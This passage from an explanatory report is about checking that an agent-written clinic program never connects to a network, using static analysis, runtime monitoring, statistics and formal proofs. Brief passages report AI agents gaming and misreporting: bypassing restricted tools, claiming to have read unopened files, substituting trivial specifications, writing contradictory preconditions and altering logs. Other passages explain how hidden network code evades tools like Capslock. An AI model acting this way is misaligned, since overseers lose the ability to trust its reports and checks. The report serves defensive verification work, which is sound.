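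The researchers then gave the agents more specialised tools, including one that can edit only a single function, and a separate model selected the tools and rules that suited each task. This lowered the average fault rate to 6.1% for smolagents and 12.3% for OpenHands, but smolagents still made slightly more unnecessary changes to the environment than it had at the start. The agents also kept their general-purpose tools, so OpenHands could bypass the new ones by using its file editor or running commands directly.

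The clinic should still write its ban clearly, since an agent can't follow a rule it hasn't been given. But on this evidence, extra warnings to work carefully are unlikely to make much difference on their own. Limiting what the agent can do appears to work better.

### Turning rules into checks

An operator need not rely on the agent to follow its instructions if a program can check each rule after the agent has finished. Voria and colleagues generated their scripts to measure compliance, but a project could run similar scripts on every new commit and reject any commit that fails.

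Automatic generation produced an accepted script for 62.9% of the 6,552 rules whose observance should have been visible in the files. If the 94 scripts checked by hand are typical, about 71% of the accepted scripts were correct, so roughly 45% of these rules ended up with a correct script. The researchers used small models that run on an ordinary computer, and larger models might well do better. They recommend that a person review each script before a project relies on it. Requirements that an AI writes in formal logic need human review for the same reason.

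Some kinds of rule were harder to check with scripts than others. Most instructions about how to carry out the work were dropped before the script-writing stage, because they leave nothing in the files to check. Of the remaining rules, those about configuration had the highest share with accepted scripts, at 75.6%. Rules about security were near the bottom, at 48.5%. Most of the failures across all groups occurred because the scripts didn't classify enough of the test pairs correctly or because no second script agreed with the best one.

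The clinic's four clauses differ in the same way. A script can easily compare the delivered files with a list of everything the installer needs, which covers part of the fourth clause. The first clause is much harder to check, because it covers every run of the program and all the packages.

Voria and colleagues found that many of their scripts looked for evidence of a violation and reported compliance if they found none, even when they had examined nothing relevant. This leniency is especially dangerous when checking a ban. A script for the clinic should instead fail the program whenever it cannot fully examine a package. With 40 packages, it would probably fail the program often, but each failure would identify a package that somebody still has to audit.

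## What audits and tests can show about absence

If the clinic hires an auditor, the audit will normally have five steps. The auditor lists the packages, searches them for network calls, traces whether the program can reach those calls, records what the program does when it runs, and has people or AI models review whatever is still unclear. In this example, the agent wrote the program in Go, a programming language from Google with a well-developed tool for this kind of audit.

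### Listing the packages

The inventory has to list every package in the program, including those that other packages bring in. In *What's in a Package?*, Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues (2024) started from 45 widely used Java packages and found 1,210 different packages in their dependency trees. The clinic's 40 packages could easily bring in several hundred more.

An inventory shows the auditor where to look, but not what each package does. In 2013 the developers of log4j, a Java package for keeping logs, added a lookup function in response to a feature request. The function could load an object from a remote server. It was on by default, and as Rahman and colleagues point out, most developers who relied on log4j didn't know it was there. It later caused Log4Shell, a security hole that affected most organisations with networked computers. Before Log4Shell, an inventory would have listed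 log4j as an ordinary logging package.

The auditor also has to examine the files the clinic received, because a public copy may differ from them. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) describes an attacker who published a malicious Go package under a name resembling that of a popular database package. Once Go's download service had stored a copy, the attacker changed the public repository so that the same version label pointed to clean code. Anyone who read the repository saw nothing wrong, but the service kept distributing the malicious version for years. The clinic's fourth clause requires the agent to deliver every file, so the auditor has the right files to read.

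### Searching for network calls

The simplest check is to search the source code for the names of functions that open connections. The fake database package used Go's standard function for this, `net.Dial`, so a search for that name would have found the call in seconds.

The search can find only the functions on its list. Rahman and colleagues built a list for Java from the language's documentation and the fixes for known security holes. It contains 227 functions that give access to files, the network or other processes. They then compared packages that do the same job. Among packages that help programmers connect the parts of a program, one called dagger used none of the 227 functions, while spring-context used 53. A higher count gives an auditor more to check, but it doesn't make a package more dangerous. If two packages read PDF files equally well, the clinic can ask for the one that uses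 no network functions.

The search will flag some harmless code, such as the PDF package's download function, which the indexing program never calls.

A text search can also miss network code. The program might:

- load a plug-in while it is running;
- call a function by reflection, a technique in which the program works out at run time which function to call;
- start a separate helper program that makes the connection;
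- use a native library, usually compiled from C, so that the Go source shows only a call into the library.

### Following the calls with Capslock

A call graph maps which functions in a program can call which others. An auditor follows the calls from the program's starting point to see whether any path reaches a network function. For example, if the program includes a PDF package with a download function, but no path leads to that function, the auditor doesn't count it against the program.

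Capslock, which Google (2023) released for Go, automates this. It starts with a list of labels, called capabilities, for the functions in Go's standard library. Google labels whole packages, then makes exceptions for individual functions. For example, functions in the package `os` are labelled OPERATING_SYSTEM by default, but the function that changes a file's owner is labelled FILES. Capslock then builds the call graph and searches it for paths from the program's packages to labelled functions. If the image package calls a function that in turn calls one that opens a connection, Capslock labels the image package NETWORK.

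Capslock also prints an example of each path. When Google ran Capslock on Capslock's own source code, the report showed a path from `main` through `LoadPackages`, `Load`, `defaultDriver` and `findExternalDriver` to `Cmd.Run`, which starts another program. This was expected because Capslock uses another Go tool to load the packages it analyses. A similar path in the clinic's program could lead the auditor to the image package's update check without a thirty-day wait.

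The NETWORK label covers connecting to other computers, connecting to sockets on the same machine and listening for connections. This fits the clinic's second clause fairly well, since the clause counts sockets that stay within the machine. But the clause also covers opening a file on another computer, which a program can do with ordinary file functions. Capslock labels those functions FILES, and every indexing program will have that label.

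### Where Capslock reports too much or too little

Capslock can report capabilities that the program never uses. Google's *Caveats* explains that the tool assumes any block of code within a function might run. Suppose the PDF package has one function for opening documents, which downloads the file if given a web address and otherwise reads it from the disk. The indexing program only passes this function files on the disk. Capslock would still report NETWORK, although no run would connect.

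Capslock can't follow some kinds of code at all. In most of these cases it reports a different label:

| What the code does | What Capslock reports |
|---|---|
| Starts another program | EXEC |
| Calls a native library in C | CGO |
| Calls assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) | ARBITRARY_EXECUTION |
| Uses reflection in a way the tool can't follow | REFLECT |
| Uses unsafe pointers, which can overwrite parts of the program | UNSAFE_POINTER |
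| Takes a path that defeats the analysis for some other reason | UNANALYZED |
| Has a data race on certain types of variable | Nothing |

A Capslock report that doesn't list NETWORK is therefore not enough to show that a package makes no network connections. Many packages that read images rely on a C library, and if the clinic's package does too, the update check might be inside that library. Capslock would report CGO but would not analyze the C code.

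These other labels are common. The sample report in Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* covers a project with 45 packages and contains all six in the table except CGO. For a 2023 version of gRPC, a Go library for communication between programs, deps.dev's *google.golang.org/grpc* lists 1,137 network entries and 1,919 unanalysed ones, counting direct and indirect calls.

The data race, in the last row of the table, is the most difficult case because the auditor gets no warning. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same piece of memory at once, at least one of them changes it, and the result depends on which gets there first. In Go, a race on certain types of variable can make the program do anything, including call a network function. This is unlikely to open a connection by accident, but someone could use it to hide one deliberately.

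The auditor also has to set Capslock to the operating system the clinic uses. A package can contain separate files for Windows and Linux, and Capslock reads only the files for the selected system. If the clinic uses Windows and the auditor leaves the tool set to Linux, the report will not cover the Windows files.

Capslock is especially useful when a package changes. Google's *Using Capslock* describes a mode that compares a new version with a saved report on the old one, and git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) uses Capslock to stop a build automatically when the program or one of its packages gains a capability. If a new version of the image package had introduced the update check, and the check was written in Go, either tool could have detected it.

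### Why a strict tool must reject some harmless programs

A better tool than Capslock could raise fewer false alarms and leave less code unanalysed. But no tool can give the right answer for every program. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute. For network connections, the argument goes as follows:

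1. No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved this in 1936.
2. Take any program *Q* that only calculates and never uses a network. Write a new program *P* that runs *Q* and, if *Q* stops, opens a connection.
3. *P* therefore opens a connection if and only if *Q* stops.
4. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program ever connects. By applying it to *P*, anyone could find out whether *Q* stops. Since this would work for every *Q*, it contradicts the first premise, so no such tool exists.

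A strict tool, one that always accepts or rejects and never accepts a program that can connect, must reject some programs that never connect. Otherwise it would be right about every program, which the argument rules out.

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have, so a tool could in principle check every state of a real machine. This doesn't help in practice, because 8 gigabytes of memory can be in about 2^69,000,000,000 states.

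A more useful objection is that the clinic needs an answer for only one program, and the theorem doesn't show that this program is hard to check. An indexing program mostly opens files, recognises text and writes entries, and a tool may well be able to analyse all of that.

The clinic can also refuse any program that the tool can't analyse, since a mistaken rejection exposes no records. The auditor could reject every version with an EXEC, CGO or UNANALYZED label and tell the agent to try again with simpler packages. This would be unreasonable with a human programmer who needed a month for each version, but it is much more practical with an agent that can rewrite the program in an afternoon. The main drawback is likely to be lower quality, because the best text-recognition package may depend on a C library.

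*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to a different problem. Its tool, FLINT, looks for places where a web application lets one user read or change another user's data. An AI model lists the points where the application touches stored data and the checks that seem to protect them. The model can flag any of these points as suspect, but only a separate program that analyses the code can clear one. If that program can't verify a check, the point stays open as a lead. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, FLINT reported 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model auditing the code alone reported 46.7%. The researchers also gave FLINT 2,926 invented claims about protective checks, and none of them cleared an access known to be unprotected.

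Refusal works only if the tool detects its own failures. Capslock gives no warning about data races, so the clinic could not refuse a program on that ground. Infer, a static analyser from Meta, has a related problem. According to its documentation, its main algorithms miss nothing in an idealised model of how programs run, but real programs run differently, so its developers don't claim that it considers every path through an application.

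### Recording the program while it runs

A program in any language normally has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An auditor who records these calls can catch connections made through C libraries, plug-ins and reflection, as long as the code runs during the recording.

GoLeash, a tool by Cesarano and colleagues, records each system call and the chain of functions that led to it, and uses the chain to identify the package responsible. It first learns what each package does in normal use, then raises an alarm or stops the program when a package does something new.

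The researchers tested GoLeash on five large Go projects, including Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. They inserted five kinds of malicious behaviour, such as sending configuration data to a remote server, into every package that ran during normal use, one at a time. GoLeash detected 98% of the 3,265 altered programs, while a simpler monitor with one set of permissions for the whole program detected 32%. The researchers were testing their own tool, but the gap is easy to explain because these projects use the network legitimately, so the simpler monitor already allowed network connections. The clinic's program should never use the network, so even the simpler monitor would raise an alarm at any connection. Knowing which package was responsible would then help the agent fix the program.

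When the researchers hid the malicious code for two of the behaviours using plug-ins, reflection, separate programs or C code, the average detection rate stayed between 92% and 100%.

Cesarano and colleagues also compared GoLeash with Capslock on the same five projects. Added together, their counts show how differently the two methods cover a program:

| Packages in the five projects | Number |
|---|---|
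| Ran during the test and appeared in Capslock's call graph | 288 |
| Ran during the test but did not appear in the call graph | 365 |
| Appeared in the call graph but did not run | 1,056 |

About 62% of the packages never ran, so the recordings contain no evidence about them. Another 21% ran without appearing in Capslock's graph, typically because the program reached them through reflection or plug-ins. An auditor using only one of the methods would have missed a large part of each project.

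In the 288 packages that both tools could examine, GoLeash detected the data-sending code in 284 and Capslock in 176. The researchers counted a detection only if the inserted code gave the package a capability it didn't already have, so code added to a package that legitimately used the network could go undetected. Capslock's result therefore doesn't mean that it overlooks four in ten network calls. This problem wouldn't arise in a program where no package should have the NETWORK label. However, when the researchers examined a sample of cases by hand, Capslock had occasionally missed capabilities that the package clearly used.

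The auditor should also record packets, the units of data that travel over a network, preferably from a second machine. If the indexing program gets the mail program to send an error report, the packet recording will include it even if the auditor records system calls from the indexing program alone. A failed attempt to connect produces a system call but may produce no packets. The clinic's second clause counts failed attempts, so the auditor needs both recordings. Both recordings should start before installation, because the fourth clause also forbids network events while the installer runs.

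Recordings can also be audited after a program has run. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) had seven coding agents train small AI models from scratch, in 245 runs, and forbade them to use the internet. After each run, the researchers checked the agent's output logs, tool calls and file snapshots, and disqualified any run that broke the rules. This is sensible for a benchmark, because discarding the score removes the unfair advantage. But if the clinic discovers from a log that its program sent patient records to a server, it can't get them back. Such audits also depend on complete logs, so an agent or program that can alter its own log can hide a violation.

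### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose the auditor runs the program 1,000 times on different scans and records no network event. Let *p* be the probability that a single run makes a connection. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

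*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of runs, or about 0.3% per run. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

A rate of 0.3% is still high for a program that handles confidential records, because the program would make about three connections in the next 1,000 runs. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean runs. No number of runs lowers it to zero, which the clinic's first clause requires. A proof avoids this limit because it is based on the code, not on a sample of runs.

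The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such trials would produce 1,000 clean runs. It isn't the probability that the rate is below 0.3%. To calculate that, the auditor would need a prior, an estimate of how likely the different rates were before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that the prior is especially important when a test has found no events, and that people should use all the information they have to choose it. If the auditor has already found network code in the image package, 1,000 clean runs should be less reassuring than if Capslock had reported nothing suspicious.

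The formula assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the runs in real use. If a program connects only on 1 January, an auditor who runs it 1,000 times in March will find no connections. Another million runs that month would also find none, because the probability of a connection in each run is zero. The bound of 0.3% is correct for runs in March, but it does not apply to 1 January, when every run will connect.

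The auditor could set the computer's clock to a random date before each run. Each run would then have a 1 in 365 chance of landing on 1 January, and the probability that all 1,000 runs miss it would be

(364/365)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.064

or about 6%. It would be better to test each date once, which is certain to find the connection in 365 runs. The image package needs a slightly different test, because its timer starts at installation. The auditor would have to install the program, move the clock forward 30 days and run it again.

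These tests work only if somebody thinks to change the date. A connection could also depend on the ten-thousandth record, a full disk or a particular surname. If it required a particular day of the year and a particular surname out of 50,000, there would be more than 18 million combinations to try. Fuzzing tools generate huge numbers of unusual inputs and can cover many more cases than a person could, but only for the conditions they have been set up to vary.

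### Human and AI reviewers

By this stage the auditor may have a list of packages that Capslock couldn't fully analyse and that the tests may not have fully exercised. Somebody has to read the code in those packages, but Google warns in its notes on Capslock that even careful human review can miss errors in a program's logic, especially ones hidden on purpose.

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each overlooks a hidden connection 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 4% of the time. If they always miss the same connections, both will overlook it 20% of the time and the second review adds nothing. The clinic therefore has good reason to ask whether an AI model can fairly review code that it, or a similar model, wrote.

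*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models favour their own code. The models chose between two solutions to short programming problems without being told who had written them. Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's solutions in the same pairs, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. The difference of about 11 percentage points could be favouritism, but much of it came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution included a written description of what the code did, Claude chose it 84% of the time. After the researchers gave all the code a uniform style, they found no significant preference for a model's own work. DeepSeek, whose code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

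This is mildly reassuring, but the models were choosing the better of two short programs, which is very different from searching a large one for a hidden connection. Even if two models show no favouritism, they could overlook the same line because they learned from similar code. The models' preference for documented code is also a problem. An agent's code usually has plenty of comments, and a comment such as "works entirely offline" may make a reviewer less suspicious whether or not it is true.

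Yang, Kang and colleagues found a real example of code that misled a model in this way. A business application appeared to check whether a user was allowed to delete an access token, a credential that lets other software use the application. The check compared the user's details with a record built from those same details, so it approved everyone. The model reported no faults when asked to look for them, and it cited the useless check as evidence when asked whether the application restricted deletion. An "offline mode" setting that the rest of the clinic's program never reads could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

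*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that leading instructions can influence a model's judgement of code. The clinic should therefore ask a reviewer to list every place where the program or its packages could cause a network event, with the file and line for each, rather than to "confirm that the program is offline". It should also ask for a second list of every file the reviewer didn't read. The auditor can check this list against the reviewer's access records, since agents often claim to have read files they never opened.

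A different kind of check will probably help more than another reviewer of the same kind. In the 288 packages that both Capslock and GoLeash could examine, only three instances of the data-sending code escaped both tools. Capslock reads code and GoLeash records behaviour, so they tend to fail for different reasons. A human or AI reviewer can then concentrate on the code that neither tool covers, such as a C library that runs only when a scan has an unusual format.

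## How a proof of absence works

An audit may leave the clinic with code that no tool could follow and conditions that no test created. A proof addresses both problems because it covers every possible run, and the verifier, a tool that checks a program against a specification written in logic, rejects any part for which it has no proof. But the agent has to write the program in a form the verifier can handle, and a person or an AI has to find the proof.

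### Preconditions and postconditions

A precondition is a statement that must be true when a procedure starts, and a postcondition is one that must be true when it ends. For a procedure that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P3*, write a specification as a pair (*P*, *Q*), where *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition. A program π meets the specification if, for every input *x*,

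*P*(*x*) ⇒ π stops on *x*, and *Q* holds for *x* and the result

The formula guarantees nothing about inputs that violate *P*. The procedure may do anything with an empty list, so the caller has to make sure the list isn't empty.

To check a program, a verifier turns it into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true for the program to meet its specification. Wherever one procedure calls another, the verifier has to prove the called procedure's precondition from the facts known at that point, and may then rely on the postcondition after the call. A loop needs an invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves, because the verifier can't check an unlimited number of passes one by one. Tu and colleagues explain that automatic solvers can prove simple obligations, such as those about basic arithmetic, but harder ones need an interactive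 prover and someone to guide it.

Preconditions on the network procedures express the clinic's ban better than a postcondition would, because the verifier checks them at every call. The postcondition "no connection is open" can be true at the end of a run in which the program connected, sent a record and disconnected. A program that runs until somebody switches off the computer may also never reach the point where a postcondition applies.

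### A proof for the clinic's program

Suppose the agent rewrites the indexing program so that it can affect the outside world only through an effectful interface with these seven procedures:

| Procedure | Purpose | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| ListScans() | List the files in the scan folder | None |
| ReadFile(path) | Read a file | The path is on the internal disk |
| WriteFile(path, text) | Write a file | The path is in the index folder |
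| Connect(address) | Open a network connection | false |
| LookUp(name) | Look up a network name | false |
| StartProgram(name) | Start another program | false |
| SendRequest(program, message) | Ask a running program to do something | false |

ListScans also has a postcondition: every path it returns is on the internal disk, and none is a web address.

The precondition "false" is never true, so the verifier can accept a call to Connect only when the facts known at that point contradict each other. Such a contradiction means that no run reaches the call.

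The PDF package, which Capslock would flag for a download that the indexing program never triggers, shows how this works. In simplified form, with text recognition and the writing of the index left out, the code is:

```
procedure OpenDocument(source)
  requires OnDisk(source) and not WebAddress(source)
{
  if WebAddress(source) { Connect(source) }
  else                  { ReadFile(source) }
}

procedure Main()
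{
  for each path in ListScans() { OpenDocument(path) }
}
```

Three of the calls have preconditions, so the verifier has three obligations to prove:

| Call | Obligation | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Connect, in OpenDocument | OnDisk(source) ∧ ¬WebAddress(source) ∧ WebAddress(source) ⇒ false | The source cannot both be and not be a web address |
| ReadFile, in OpenDocument | OnDisk(source) ∧ ¬WebAddress(source) ⇒ OnDisk(source) | The conclusion is one of the assumptions |
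| OpenDocument, in Main | path ∈ ListScans() ⇒ OnDisk(path) ∧ ¬WebAddress(path) | It is the postcondition of ListScans |

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Main has no precondition, which matters because staff can start the program in any situation. A proof that assumed special starting conditions would hold only when staff met them.

The rest of the argument leads from these obligations to NoNet, the requirement that no run contains a network event:

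1. The program can cause a network event only by calling a procedure in the interface.
2. The verifier has proved that the program calls each procedure only when its precondition is true.
3. The precondition of Connect, LookUp, StartProgram and SendRequest is never true, so the program never calls them.
4. ListScans, ReadFile and WriteFile cause no network event when their preconditions are true.
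5. Therefore no run contains a network event, and Traces(*S*) ⊆ NoNet.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of scans, the date or the contents of any record, so it holds whatever they are. It also holds for a run that never ends, because each call must satisfy its precondition when it happens.

The verifier has not proved that the interface is the only way out, or that the three file procedures behave as described. Kamran and colleagues give an exact condition for the procedures. If Π is the safety property, then for every procedure *f* in the interface and every input *x*,

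pre(*f*, *x*) ⇒ Π holds at every point while *f* runs on *x*

where pre(*f*, *x*) means that *x* satisfies the precondition of *f*. For Connect this is automatically true, since nothing satisfies "false". For ReadFile it is a real claim about how the procedure works, and it would fail if OnDisk accepted a folder that is really on another computer. Somebody has to check this by reading the code, but it is the code of three short procedures and not of 40 packages.

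Now add the image package. Its update check amounts to this line:

```
if days_since_installation >= 30 { Connect(publisher) }
```

The obligation is "days_since_installation ≥ 30 ⇒ false", which is untrue when the number of days is 30. The verifier therefore rejects the program without running it or moving the clock forward. It would also reject a program that connected only when given a particular date and a particular surname, a combination a tester might never try.

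No tool can determine for every program whether it has a given property, so the verifier will sometimes reject a harmless program, and the agent then has to rewrite it more simply.

### Leaving the network procedures out

The agent could also build an interface that has no network procedures. A program that mentions Connect would then fail to compile because the name would be undefined, so nobody would have to prove that the program never calls it. The clinic's expert could confirm the ban by reading a list of three procedures and their preconditions.

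The drawback is that this rejects network code even when no run would reach it. The PDF package wouldn't compile until the agent had removed the download branch. With the precondition "false", the branch can stay, but the agent has to add a precondition to OpenDocument and the verifier has to prove that every caller satisfies it. An agent can usually delete an unwanted function quickly, so leaving the procedures out is probably the better choice for the clinic. The precondition "false" is more useful when removing a package's network code might break something else.

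Some programming languages make it natural to leave out effects. In Lean and Rocq, which people use both to write programs and to prove things about them, an ordinary function can only compute a result from its inputs. The agent could write the text recognition and indexing as such functions, and add a short host program that passes them each scan and saves the result. The search for network code could then focus on the host program.

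Whichever kind of interface is used, the program must be unable to bypass it. Kamran and colleagues consider this enforceable in any language where programs can reach system calls only through the standard library. The clinic's program is written in Go, which allows C libraries and assembly code that can make system calls without the standard library. The agent would therefore have to either avoid those features and use a tool such as Capslock to confirm their absence, or write the program in another language.

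### Letting the builder supply the proof

Nobody at the clinic could write a proof like this, and the clinic has little reason to take the agent's word that it has written one. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997, was designed for this situation. The builder does the hard work of finding a proof, and the receiver does the much easier work of checking it:

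1. The receiver states a safety policy, such as the preconditions of the interface.
2. The builder delivers the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's own software works out the proof obligations from the delivered program.
4. A small checker goes through the proof and confirms that it establishes those obligations.
5. The receiver runs the program only if the checker accepts the proof.

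The receiver works out the proof obligations from the program it received, so the builder can't pass off a proof about a different program that meets the policy. Kamran and colleagues point out that this also protects against tampering in transit. Anyone who changes the code so that it breaks the policy would need a new proof, and no valid one exists.

Necula was thinking of programs that one computer sends to another to run. According to Kamran and colleagues, early applications covered basic guarantees, such as memory safety (the program uses only the memory it is entitled to) and limits on which data a program may access. Separating the writing of proofs from the checking suits AI just as well, since a language model can fail hundreds of times before it finds a proof that the checker accepts.

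Mathematicians recently did this kind of checking on a large scale. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists in Lean confirmed the proof about a day later with several independent checkers. They ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The clinic should likewise check the agent's proof before running anything else in the delivery.

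### GPT-4 and one file path

Kamran and colleagues applied proof-carrying code to language models in 2024. In their system, a component called the verification condition generator is meant to turn each safety property the user picks into preconditions on the interface. The model receives the task, the procedures with their preconditions and five worked examples. It then writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If the verifier rejects the code, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with a limit of five attempts.

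The researchers tested the system on one task, which was to write a function that adds a file name to the path of a fixed folder, `/home/user/documents/`. A name such as `../../etc/passwd` is dangerous because each pair of dots moves up one folder, so the finished path can lead to a sensitive file elsewhere. When GPT-4 wrote the function in Python without the system, the function joined the two parts and would have accepted that name. With the system, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed the verifier on the first attempt. This used about 3,350 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and cost about 11 cents.

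One success on one very small task is weak evidence. The function only builds a path and doesn't open any file. The researchers also wrote the preconditions by hand, because they had not yet automated the condition generator. For these properties the translation was one-to-one, and they believe a program could do it. Translation would be harder for the clinic, where a single sentence about network connections became five clauses.

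GPT-4's function has a precondition that the file name contains no dangerous pattern, which leaves whoever calls the function to test the name. This is legitimate, and OpenDocument does the same with web addresses. But some code in a complete program has to check the name that a user typed and refuse a bad one. A clinic that received only verified fragments would still have to find out whether anyone had written that check.

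A model could also pass verification by writing preconditions that contradict each other. No caller could meet them, so the verifier would accept any code in the function. Kamran and colleagues checked for this by adding the line `assert false` to the function. The verifier accepts that line only if no run can reach it, so a rejection shows that the preconditions are consistent.

In this system the model adds annotations to its code, and an automatic solver on the receiver's computer uses them to find the proof. The solver is itself a large and complicated program. Lean and Rocq are closer to Necula's idea, because there the model supplies a finished proof and a small core program, the kernel, checks it.

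Kamran and colleagues left an interface for network access to future work. Much of the later research on AI and program proofs has tried to prove that a program does everything its specification requires, which is more ambitious than proving safety.

### What a full proof cost before AI

The best-known proof of that kind concerns seL4, a small operating-system core, or kernel (unrelated to a prover's kernel). Its developers completed their first proof in 2009, when seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was roughly 200,000 lines long and established functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. In 2013 the developers added a proof of information-flow security, a form of noninterference. If an administrator sets up seL4 to keep two programs apart, neither can use the kernel to learn the other's data.

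The proofs assume that the processor behaves as the model describes. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly were correct. The information-flow proof doesn't cover timing, so one program's running time might still reveal information to another. It also assumes that no device writes to memory without going through the kernel.

seL4 took 22 person-years of effort for 8,700 lines, or about two and a half person-years per thousand lines. At that rate, a 5,000-line indexing program would take nearly 13 person-years, not counting the packages. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, took less effort, but still far more than a clinic could manage. Tu and colleagues put the effort at 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq, eight times the length of the compiler.

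The clinic has to prove much less than the seL4 developers, who had to show that the kernel does the right thing in every situation. It only has to know that certain calls never happen, so the proof would hold even if the index were full of mistakes. Kamran and colleagues expect safety proofs to be easier for language models too, because the statements are simpler and often similar across programs.

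Alternatively, the clinic could run its indexing program on a kernel like seL4 and give it no access to the network hardware. The kernel's proof would then hold regardless of what the 40 packages contain, so the clinic would not need a proof about the indexing program.

### What AI agents can prove

AI systems became good at mathematical proof before they became good at proofs about software. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, became known for solving olympiad problems with formal proofs in Lean. Tu and colleagues take this success as a sign that AI could reason about programs too, but warn that proofs about programs tend to be more complex and involve more context.

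Their agent, AutoRocq, writes a proof step by step, looking up useful facts in Rocq and using Rocq's error messages to correct mistakes. It proved 48.0% of a set of mathematical statements but only 30.9% of the statements taken from programs. In one successful case, it had to show that a variable must equal 10, given six assumptions about the program. Of the 59 steps it tried, 48 failed, but it still finished in under three minutes.

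Agents do better on short exercises. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Claude Code proved implementations correct for 87.5% of the problems in CLEVER, a set of programming tasks in Lean. Results also vary considerably with the model. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, translate ten Python functions into the language of a verifier called Why3. It succeeded on all the simplest functions in one or two tries, but failed to produce a proof for bubble sort, a basic sorting method, in the ten tries allowed. About half of its errors came from gaps in its knowledge of the verifier's libraries. When it couldn't prove a complicated postcondition, it substituted the simplest one available, which is dangerous if nobody reads the specification afterwards.

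Larger programs remain difficult. Li and colleagues gave four models three sets of tasks, each of which required a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. A task could cost up to $30 and take up to three hours. Their own method gave the following results:

| Tasks | Number | Solved, from weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises (Verina) | 189 | 72.0% to 77.2% |
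| Classical algorithms (AlgoVeri) | 77 | 39.0% to 48.1% |
| Core functions of real software libraries (Lean4Commit0) | 108 | 15.7% to 22.2% |

The library tasks are harder partly because their specifications connect several functions. For example, a program that stores a setting and later looks it up must get back the value it stored, and a higher-priority setting must override a lower-priority one. A proof has to follow the data from one function to the next. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between models don't mean much, but the drop from exercises to libraries is too large to be chance.

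These rates probably understate what agents could do for the clinic, because the tasks required full correctness. But the agents wrote the programs in those tasks from scratch, while the clinic's 40 packages already exist and their developers did not write them with proofs in mind.

How a program is written can greatly affect how hard it is to prove correct. Li and colleagues give the example of finding the largest number in a list. One version compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same pattern. Another goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. It gives the same answer, but its proof needs an extra statement that covers every possible starting value of the "largest so far", which the agent has to come up with. Most agents write the program first and discover such problems later. The method of Li and colleagues makes the agent plan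 the program and the proof together, and it raised the share of tasks solved by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of the two simpler methods. In one task, deleting an item from a data structure, an agent that had written its program first produced 6,344 lines on one approach without finishing the proof, while the agent that planned both finished in 1,105 lines.

The clinic should therefore ask for the interface and the proof in its first message. If an agent has already written several thousand lines that use network-capable packages throughout, starting again may be easier than proving anything about the existing code.

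Tools for turning large programs into proof obligations are another bottleneck. The Lean project acknowledged in June that this step "has not scaled so far" with proof assistants, and that researchers had found the same problem in Rocq (Lean, 2026). More computing power may make up for some of this. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of agents proved the theorem in Lean in just under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens. But this was mathematics, and few software projects could justify that much effort to prove a single statement.

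### The proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, published the largest application of AI to software proofs that this report describes. They worked on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing such software. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the functions through which data enters a library, don't crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs.

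A test of this kind runs a function on many inputs and checks whether it crashes. The specification requires that the function not crash on any input that meets the conditions. One of the errors that came to light, in a program that decodes images, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so years of testing had missed it. Others included a faulty counter that could make a decompression program write outside its own memory. Claude corrected the errors it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

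The proofs are about the compiled code that the processor runs, not the source code that programmers read. This would greatly help the clinic, because Capslock can't analyse a C library inside the image package, but after compilation the library consists of the same kind of instructions as everything else.

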